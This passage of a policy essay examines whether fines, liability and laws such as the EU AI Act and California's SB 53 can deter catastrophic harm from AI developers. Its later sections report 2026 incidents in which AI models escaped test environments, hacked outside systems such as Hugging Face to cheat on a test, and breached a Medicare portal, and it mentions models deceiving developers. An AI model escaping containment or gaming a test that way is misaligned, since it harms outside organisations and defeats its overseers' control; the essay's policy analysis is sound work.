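Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asked which developers could pay $20 billion in damages. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not an estimate of what a disaster would cost. Using company finances from around mid-2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, and that smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. For OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, the answer depended on whether investors would provide more money after such a loss.

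Anthropic can now clearly pass this test. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its November 2026 stock-market listing, and that its operations were generating cash. A $20 billion judgment would have taken about a sixth of these holdings. The listing raised at least another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

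OpenAI would find it harder. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In early December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, the same size as Trout's hypothetical liability. It had reportedly raised $11 billion in early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its revenue is growing quickly, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) put its operating loss for the third quarter alone at more than $10.9 billion.

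Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would have good reason to put in another $20 billion rather than let it fail, but only if they still believed in the company after learning what it had done.

These valuations show roughly how much the owners could lose, which is what matters for deterrence. Victims could probably collect far less. A valuation depends mostly on expected profits, which a disaster could destroy. Much of an AI company's remaining value lies in its algorithms and staff, and Trout points out that the staff can leave easily because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Other creditors would also want payment. Tully reports that Anthropic has committed to $630 billion of computing contracts, 70 percent of which it cannot cancel. Trout counts Elon Musk's personal fortune in favour of his company xAI, but shareholders don't normally have to pay their company's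 debts.

Rising valuations, however, have changed Shavell's arithmetic for the largest developers. Dina puts Anthropic's market value at $1.4 trillion. In principle, its owners could bear the full $1 trillion of harm in the earlier example, which would give them a reason to spend up to $10 billion on removing the risk. They would still have too little reason to take precautions if the harm were much larger. A 1 percent risk of $20 trillion in harm would justify spending up to $200 billion, but owners who could lose only $1.4 trillion would have reason to spend only $14 billion.

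Trout concludes that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay full damages, is not the main problem with large developers' incentives. Trout's gut feeling is that neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Late-2026 finances mostly support Trout's conclusion for an accident of that size, but not for a disaster a thousand times larger or for small developers that build dangerous models.

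### No court, victim or defendant may remain

Imposing a sanction after a disaster requires someone to bring a case, a court to hear it, and an offender to pay. Any of these can be missing even if society survives. The developer may have closed. The managers who approved the project may have left, since, as Trout notes, they often hold their posts for only a few years. If many AI agents from different companies cause a disaster together, a court may be unable to attribute the harm to any one developer.

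In the deterrence condition, let *p* now be the chance that a violation causes a disaster, and *s* the chance that someone can still collect the penalty *f* afterwards. The expected penalty is then *psf*. If *s* is 10 percent, the penalty must be ten times as large to deter as well as one that is certain to be collected, and the developer may not have that much to lose. If *s* is zero, as it would be after human extinction, no later penalty can deter.

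Developers have a personal reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them too, but they still need a legal threat. Their own lives are a tiny share of what is at stake, and they may underestimate the danger or believe that a rival will take the same risk if they don't. Anthropic builds frontier models even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation (cited in Trout).

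Trout proposes targeting disasters that society would survive. If the same failures can cause both survivable catastrophes and extinction, preventing the former should also make the latter less likely. For example, a developer that protects its models from theft because it fears a lawsuit also makes the most dangerous thefts harder. But this depends on the two risks sharing causes. An AI system that behaves well until it can take control might cause no smaller disasters first, and liability for smaller disasters would then do little to prevent the final one.

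### Why a developer might doubt the threat

Punishing a developer for causing an epidemic doesn't undo the deaths. Governments punish partly to deter future offenders, and that reason disappears if there can't be any. Suppose that closing the developer would cost the public $50 billion in lost services. If closure would reduce the chance of another $5 trillion disaster by two percentage points, it would save $100 billion in expected harm, and the government should do it. If the disaster could never recur, closure would cost $50 billion and prevent nothing. A developer that foresees this may not believe the threat of closure, although everyone would have been safer if it had.

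A threat of damages is more credible than a threat of closure because victims want the money whether or not the case deters anyone else. Anger also makes punishment more likely, since people often want to punish a wrongdoer even if it leaves them worse off. A legislature can strengthen the threat by fixing the penalty in advance and leaving the decision to independent courts, which don't have to consider whether punishment is still worthwhile.

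The government might also rescue the company. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise never to bail out a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster. Companies that expect such help have less reason to be careful, which some economists call charity hazard. The usual example is the banks that were too big to fail in the 2008 financial crisis. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will cover its liabilities, a $100 billion penalty deters it no more than a guaranteed $50 billion penalty.

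Even a credible threat may have little effect if the disaster seems too unlikely. People tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to greatly exaggerate them. Optimists often accept the average risk but think their own is lower. According to Trout, research has found similar biases among managers. A chief executive who treats a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster as zero will ignore the penalty attached to it, however severe.

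### Nobody learns from a second case

Authorities and companies usually improve their rules after seeing what goes wrong. Harré describes an automated scheduling system at Amazon that gave workers shifts with less than eight hours between them. Absences, safety incidents and eventually protests followed, and Amazon abandoned the system. Harré also found that algorithmic trading firms changed their rules faster after major market disruptions. In both cases, people could see what had gone wrong and were still able to correct it.

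Market pressure also works better when failures recur. Trout argues that AI companies invest heavily in reducing false answers because reliable models win customers. Companies don't win customers in the same way by preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Older firms in industries that have already experienced catastrophes tend to manage rare risks better, but an industry can't learn from a disaster it doesn't survive.

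A long period without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose every release of a frontier model carries the same independent risk of disaster, *p*. The chance that *n* releases all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the risk were 3 percent per release, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 releases safely. To rule out a risk of one in 10,000 per release with 95 percent confidence, a regulator would have to observe about 30,000 safe releases. Even this calculation understates the problem, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence if companies report them.

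### One-off, irreversible or simply too large?

These failures have different causes, and a harm can have one of them without the others.

| Failure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| **Escalation starts too low** | Irreversibility: no one can undo the damage from a violation that the authority treated leniently |
| **The future stops mattering** | A one-off event: the violator has no later dealings to lose, or no longer needs them |
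| **Penalties stop at the offender's assets** | Size: the harm exceeds what the owners can lose |
| **No court, victim or defendant remains** | Extreme size, although a small company can also close after a small harm |
| **The developer doubts the threat** | A one-off and irreversible harm: punishment would neither restore anything nor deter anyone else |
| **Nobody learns from a second case** | A one-off event: there is no later case in which to apply the lesson |

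In the hospital outage described earlier, the main problem is the loss of future dealings, which ordinary damages can largely make up for. With suicides linked to chatbots, the main problem is starting with a mild sanction.

Even a reversible harm can be too large for a sanction to work. Trout gives the example of an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. Suppose engineers restore everything within a month, but customers lose $2 trillion in the meantime. Nothing is permanently broken, and the developer could make the same mistake again, but its owners still can't pay for the harm.

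## What do experiments and models of an AI race show about punishment?

Villages, factories and banks differ in too many ways to show how far punishment depends on people meeting again, but a laboratory can isolate that feature. Economists have compared groups that stay together with groups that break up after every round. Separate research has modelled, and recently staged, a race between AI developers.

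### Partners and strangers

Fehr and Gächter divided 112 students into groups of four for *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), the working version of an article they published in 2000. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got only 0.4 back. A selfish student would contribute nothing, although all four would earn more if they all contributed.

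Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what the others had contributed and could pay to give them penalty points. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's income for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. "Partners" stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while "strangers" joined a new random group each round.

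| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Strangers, final round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Partners, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Partners, final round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Fehr and Gächter found that punishment tripled contributions among strangers, so it can work without any future dealings. The result changed little in further sessions in which no two students ever met twice. But punishment worked better among partners. By the final round, 82.5 percent of partners contributed everything they had, whereas strangers never settled on a common level. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2001) and also found a sharp rise in contributions.

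These results bear on whether anyone will punish a violator once a disaster is over. Students punished even in the last round, when it cost them money and could no longer improve anyone's behaviour. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed only 2 tokens. Median anger was 6 on a seven-point scale if the rest of the group had given 14 to 18 tokens, but 4 if they had given 3 to 7. People seem to judge a violator against what everyone else is doing, so developers in an industry where everyone cuts corners might punish a rival's corner-cutting lightly, however dangerous it was.

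To prevent a one-off harm, a threat has to work before anyone has been punished. Groups that started without punishment contributed more in the very first round after it became possible, before anyone could have used it, so the threat alone had some effect. But it did not stop all free-riding, and students punished one another most in the early rounds. Average earnings in the first round were about 40 percent lower than without punishment. Partners earned more than they had without punishment by the fourth round, and strangers only by the ninth. Among partners, students punished for giving less than the maximum gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time. A group can learn this way if it gets 20 new tokens each round, but not if an early violation destroys the project for good.

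The students didn't begin with mild penalties. They gave 6.8 punishment points to partners who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average, enough to take about two-thirds of those partners' income for the round. The screen hid each member's earlier contributions, so nobody could punish repeat offenders more heavily. Students matched the penalty to the size of the shortfall. The experiment therefore supports making penalties proportionate to seriousness, but it doesn't support leniency towards a serious first offence.

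Other experiments suggest that punishment works better when a game lasts longer. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short game, the costs of punishing outweighed the gains from cooperation. In the long game, students cooperated so reliably that they rarely had to punish, and they ended up better off than groups without punishment. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) tested graduated sanctions in a game where players share a resource that they can overuse. Penalties that grew with a player's record of violations worked better than strict ones, but only in the long term. This is the closest laboratory evidence for Ostrom's principle.

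### Games in which everyone can lose everything

Some experiments simulate a disaster. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Each group had to pay a total of €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If it fell short, there was a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, that every member would lose whatever they had kept.

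An equal share of the target was €20. At a 90 percent risk, paying it was clearly worthwhile if the others paid too, because a student would keep €20 for certain, whereas paying nothing in a group that failed would leave €4 on average. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. At a 50 percent risk, where the two options were worth the same on average, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 percent none did.

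The students could not punish each other, so the game shows how well the danger alone deters. Even when disaster was nearly certain and would hit everyone, half the groups failed to prevent it. Developers who fear a catastrophe may likewise fail to prevent one if each hopes that the others will take the precautions. Their problem is also harder because, unlike the students, they don't know how likely the disaster is or where the threshold is.

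### From students to companies

Some of what these students did probably carries over to companies, because people run them. Executives may take more care if they expect their rivals to, and voters may insist on punishing a reckless developer even if that means losing a useful service.

But punishing was easier in the laboratory than it would be in an AI race. Everyone could see how much each member had contributed, while a developer can conceal that it skipped a safety test. A student could punish by typing a number, whereas a regulator has to gather evidence and win in court. Fehr and Gächter's students also earned only about $34 on average, so their behavior is weak evidence of how well a rival's anger would deter a developer competing for a prize worth billions.

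The penalty points were also capped at a student's income for the round. That was enough for a free rider who did a few tokens' worth of damage, but it would not be enough for a judgment-proof developer, whose assets would not cover the harm it caused.

### A model of the race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have built a series of models in which developers race for a prize. The first, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), models two developers who need *W* steps to reach a breakthrough worth *B*. In each round, a developer chooses either safe development, which costs *c* and advances one step, or unsafe development, which costs nothing extra and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The developers also share a small benefit, *b*, from the products they sell in each round, and the faster one gets more of it.

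In the model, an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The probability of disaster is *p* if the developer was unsafe in every round and *p*/2 if it was unsafe in half of them. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

In a short race the prize dominates. With typical values of *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, it is worth 100 per step, compared with a product benefit of 4 per round. Ignoring the smaller amounts and measuring average earnings per round in units of *B*/*W* gives four cases:

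- Two safe developers tie and earn ½ each.
- Two unsafe developers also tie but finish *s* times sooner, so each earns (1 − *p*)*s*/2.
- An unsafe developer that faces a safe one wins and earns (1 − *p*)*s*.
- A safe developer that faces an unsafe one loses and earns nothing.

Both developers do better if both are safe when ½ > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safe development spreads is a different matter. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. Being safe pays more only if ½ + 0 > (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

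*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe development is 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. They divide races into three zones.

| Zone | Risk of disaster (*s* = 1.5) | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads without regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Innovation** | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Dilemma** | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Compliance** | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

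A regulator needs to make developers safer only in the dilemma zone. Retaliation between the developers doesn't help there. Han and colleagues added a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, much like the players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This strategy changes nothing in a short race, because a rival that is unsafe from the start gains a lead and keeps it.

Modest penalties also fail to deter unsafe development when the prize is much larger than the penalty. If the authorities catch an unsafe developer, it loses its product benefit for that round, which is at most 4 in the example, while the prize it is racing for is worth 100 per step. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and the risk of detection does deter developers. Han and colleagues find that the danger in such long races is instead that developers will be more cautious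 than is good for the group.

### How much risk counts as innovation?

The innovation zone includes races with a 30 percent chance of disaster, which would be an alarming risk to accept for a dangerous AI model. The zone is this large because of two assumptions.

The first is that earnings count per round, so a prize that arrives sooner is worth more. If developers cared only about the prize itself, two unsafe developers would earn (1 − *p*)*B*/2 each, less than the *B*/2 they would earn by being safe, and the innovation zone would disappear.

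The other assumption is that a disaster destroys only what the racers had gained. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries of a short race stay the same if the racers share the loss. But harm to outsiders can be far larger than the prize. Suppose a disaster also causes public losses of 99 times the prize. Two unsafe developers then produce an average net benefit of (1 − 100*p*)*B*, and the lower boundary falls from 33 percent to 0.33 percent. Most of the model's innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone.

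The model also depends on repeated rounds within each race and repeated races within the population. A disaster ruins one developer, but the others carry on and copy whoever did better, which is how safe development spreads in the compliance zone. It could not spread this way if a single disaster ended every race, because no developers would remain to do the copying.

### Punishing every unsafe developer

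In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added developers who punish to a model of an AI race. These developers always act safely. If a rival was unsafe in the last round, they slow it down in the next, which also slows them down somewhat. In practice, they might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it.

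Punishment makes unsafe development less common in the dilemma zone, especially if the punisher gives up little speed and the rival loses a lot. Even if the punisher loses as much speed as its rival, safe development gains the advantage throughout the zone when the loss is large enough to stop them both. A penalty too weak to overcome the rival's speed advantage leaves part of that zone unsafe.

In the innovation zone, punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little does harm by driving out fast development that would have left the developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards, in which safe developers help each other go faster, avoid this problem because fast but unsafe developers still prevail there. In the dilemma zone, however, rewards usually reduce unsafe development less than punishment does. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when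 the risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is known early to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

That advice is sensible if the two possible mistakes are about equally harmful, but they aren't when the harm is irreversible. Punishing a harmless project too heavily sacrifices some of the project's benefits, perhaps only for a while, but a regulator that relies on rewards and misjudges a dangerous project cannot correct the mistake. The warning about over-regulation is most persuasive for products whose failures mainly hurt the company that made them.

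### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator may not know which zone a race is in. To get around this, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed voluntary commitments in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before the race, each developer may offer to act safely, and the promise binds only if both agree. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. A developer that never promised can act unsafely without penalty.

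In the innovation zone, developers who refuse to promise come to dominate, and beneficial fast development continues. In the dilemma zone, developers who make promises and punish those who break them do well, because they act safely only with a rival who has also promised. If the rival refuses, they act unsafely too, so the rival gains no lead by refusing. The results are similar whether the rival or an institution imposes the penalty. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) finds that punishing all unsafe conduct makes the dilemma zone safer but suppresses innovation elsewhere, while punishing only broken promises makes the dilemma zone safer without suppressing that innovation. The penalty still has to be effective, because a weak one lets some developers promise safety and then cheat.

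This is an attractive way to treat moderate risks, but two features make it unsuitable for catastrophic ones. First, if one developer refuses to promise, the other also becomes unsafe, creating a second source of danger. Second, although the regulator doesn't need to know the risk, developers' earnings have to reflect it, because developers choose which strategy to copy based on earnings. Before the first disaster, reckless companies may look the most successful, so others may copy them.

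### The 2026 race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han had people take the place of the simulated developers. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one race against another participant. Safe development moved a player forward one step a round, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

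Only participants who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for those who were unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for those who were safe in some rounds.

From the second round onward, participants chose unsafe development 55.8 percent of the time when the risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer choices at the higher risk. The sample was too small to rule out a reduction in unsafe choices of about five percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely. Participants' risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

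At 10 percent risk, they chose unsafe development more often, 64 percent of the time. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary statistics clearly support this one. The difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and only just significant (*p* = 0.049). It is also hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10 percent group later, from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk levels are not significant.

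The rules help to explain why a severe risk deterred so little. A race lasts nine rounds on average, which gives these average earnings for players who never change their strategy:

| Own strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe, 10% risk** | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| **Always unsafe, 60% risk** | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| **Always unsafe, 90% risk** | 12.2 | 6.8 |

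At 60 and 90 percent, a player does better by matching its rival's choice to be safe or unsafe. A player who stays safe against an unsafe rival will get almost nothing, so the risk of losing everything is a weak deterrent.

Participants tended to follow their rivals. The odds that someone chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The size of this effect depends on the method. Among participants who had just been safe themselves, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis, but 1.3 times as high (*p* = 0.057) in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout.

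The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead (*p* = 0.048). This result is not significant without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just been unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they did not assign anyone to fall behind. They caution against treating these associations as causal.

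### Should penalties target the laggards?

If lagging developers take more risks, a regulator might want to watch them more closely, but the experiment offers little support for threatening them with heavier fines. The experiment had no sanctions, but its setback worked like a penalty that only the winner pays, so a player who expects to lose can ignore it. For example, a participant facing a rival who is always unsafe could be safe once, fall half a step behind and then be unsafe for the rest of the race. That participant would lose but earn 16.6 units on average with no risk of a setback, more than either strategy in the table earns against that rival at 90 percent risk.

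A start-up with few assets is in a similar position, because a large fine matters to it only if it succeeds. To deter the start-up, a penalty would have to hurt it whether or not it wins. If falling behind encourages risk-taking, as Fernández Domingos and Han suspect, a fine that only sets the start-up further back could even lead it to take more risks.

The stronger finding, that players follow an unsafe rival, is a reason to watch the leaders as well. If a regulator tolerates a leader's first unsafe release, a second developer may soon act unsafely too. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest monitoring, credible safety commitments and coordinated slowdowns as ways to break this cycle, but have not yet tested any of them with real players.

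## What penalties do AI laws provide, and how were they used after the 2026 agent breaches?

The European Union and California can already fine a frontier developer for unsafe conduct, and New York will be able to from 1 January 2027. The table compares their laws with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
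|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A breached duty, withheld information, refused access or an ignored order | A missing or false document, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own safety framework | Much the same as SB 53 | A violation that causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| **Maximum first penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training |
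| **Maximum later penalty** | The same | The same | $3 million | 30% of that cost |
| **Must harm occur first?** | No | No, but developers have to report most incidents only after harm | As in SB 53 | No, if the threat is imminent |
| **Power to stop a model** | Yes, on the EU market | None in this law | None in this law | Yes, through a court |

### The European ladder

The AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties took effect in August 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and that its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever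 it is based.

The powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can begin by talking to the developer. The Commission can then take stronger steps:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate the model itself, or appoint outside experts to do it, if the information is insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk;
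- tell the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed;
- tell the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can evaluate a model because of the risk it poses, even if the developer has answered every question, so it doesn't have to take these steps one at a time. This partly addresses Baldwin and Black's objection to escalating step by step.

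Fines are available throughout. To impose one, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but not that anyone suffered harm. When it sets the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Act has no higher maximum for repeat offenders, so a grave first offence can draw as large a fine as a repeat offence.

Refusing an information request is a separate finable offence, with the same maximum fine as breaching a safety duty. If the maximum were $1 billion for an unsafe release but only $10 million for withholding documents, a guilty developer would withhold the documents and pay the smaller fine. Equal maximums remove most of that advantage, although the Commission could still impose a smaller fine for the refusal than it would have imposed for the hidden breach.

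### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't publish or follow its framework, makes false statements about its risks, or fails to report a critical safety incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around having developers write and publish safety frameworks.

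A developer can therefore face a penalty before any harm occurs, but the penalty is small. The company in the earlier example saves $2 million by skipping a security review. If its framework promised the review, California could fine it up to $1 million for that violation. The company would still gain at least $1 million if the state caught it every time. For a developer large enough to face these penalties, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

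New York's legislature first passed a much tougher version of the RAISE Act in 2025. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the remaining duties into line with California's.

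New York kept the graduated structure. A $3 million penalty for a second violation would deter the company from skipping another review if the state caught at least two-thirds of violations. But skipping the first review would still be profitable.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts both states' definition of a critical safety incident with the one in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The federal definition would not require actual harm, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers.

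### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. Those caps would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. A court could have calculated the caps without estimating the damage from an accident that had never happened.

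The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order against a developer that broke the law. The bill required that, before training a model, developers be able to shut it down fully. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

SB 1047 was better suited to irreversible harm than either state law that followed, mainly because of these powers. The increase from 10 to 30 percent would have mattered little for a disaster that nobody could repeat. Because the penalty was based on computing costs, a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would also have faced a smaller fine.

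Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. This is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but a legislature could have changed it and kept the power to go to court before a disaster.

### The agent breaches

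In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a supposedly secure test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

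OpenAI's disclosure came in the week of 20 July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on Thursday 23 July that members of the US House had already produced a bill in response. Anthropic disclosed, probably in the last days of July, that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The date is inferred from Stan, who on 28 July still described OpenAI's case as the first on record.

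In another breach, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists this breach and a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face among incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

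California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the July breaches may not have met the legal definition. Public accounts don't mention deaths or injuries. A model's deception of its developer can count as an incident even without harm, but only if it subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether an agent that escapes in order to cheat meets all three conditions.

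OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 if it failed to follow its own framework. Even then, the maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation.

### How the EU responded

The Commission gained its enforcement powers within days of the disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The first requests had gone out by 9 October, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them to the Act's scientific advisers (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). She said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not break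 out of.

Virkkunen didn't name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named them on 14 October, so some accounts date the investigation from that date.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December, it had said publicly only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

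More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still using one of the mildest enforcement measures available to it. That is defensible for these breaches because both companies expect to sell in Europe for years and had disclosed the incidents themselves, and because the Commission needed to know what had gone wrong before it could judge a remedy. Braithwaite would probably also have started with dialogue.

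The same pace would be too slow for an emergency. If an agent that can break into live systems escapes with a more harmful goal than cheating on a test, the damage may be complete before the Commission sends its first request for information. The Commission can help only if it learns of a weakness in the test environment beforehand and has the staff and legal authority to act on it.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

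The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both breaches happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over them.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would penalise the developer for failing to assess the risks rather than for running a test.

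The argument is plausible but not decisive. A company that hasn't yet put a model on the market can answer that a duty to assess the risks of development must apply only to models that are or will be on sale. Otherwise the exclusion for testing would have little effect.

The exclusion has an exception for tests in real-world conditions, meaning tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world, but OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside a laboratory, so a reply based on this exception seems weaker.

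Whether a company had already released a model when it escaped could matter more, because it would then be harder to call the test a pre-release activity. The answer could differ among the two OpenAI models and the one at Anthropic.

If the lawyers who favour the companies are right that the Act applies only from the day a model is released, it has a serious gap. A developer can lose control of a model before release, so the Act would come too late for some of the worst harms. Even uncertainty about the Act's reach weakens deterrence, because it lowers the expected fine.

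Either company would probably challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A ruling might take years, but every other developer would then know whether the Act covers its laboratories.

### Thirty-six people

The AI Office unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Stan pointed out that they would have to supervise some of the richest companies in the world. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do some of the work, but someone still has to choose what to examine and understand the results.

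Castellón's small fines worked because its guards watched closely, which a unit of 36 will struggle to do. The Commission also cannot follow Becker's cheapest design and make up for weak detection with ever larger fines, because the AI Act caps them. Once a fine reaches the cap, the Commission can increase the expected penalty only by detecting more breaches or winning more cases.

More staff could therefore be very good value. If a developer faces a maximum fine of $12 billion, raising the chance that the Commission detects a breach by one percentage point adds $120 million to the expected penalty. Doubling the unit by hiring 36 more people would cost about €7 million a year if each earned €200,000. It isn't clear how much they would improve detection, but even a small improvement would be worth far more than their salaries.

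### The bills in Congress

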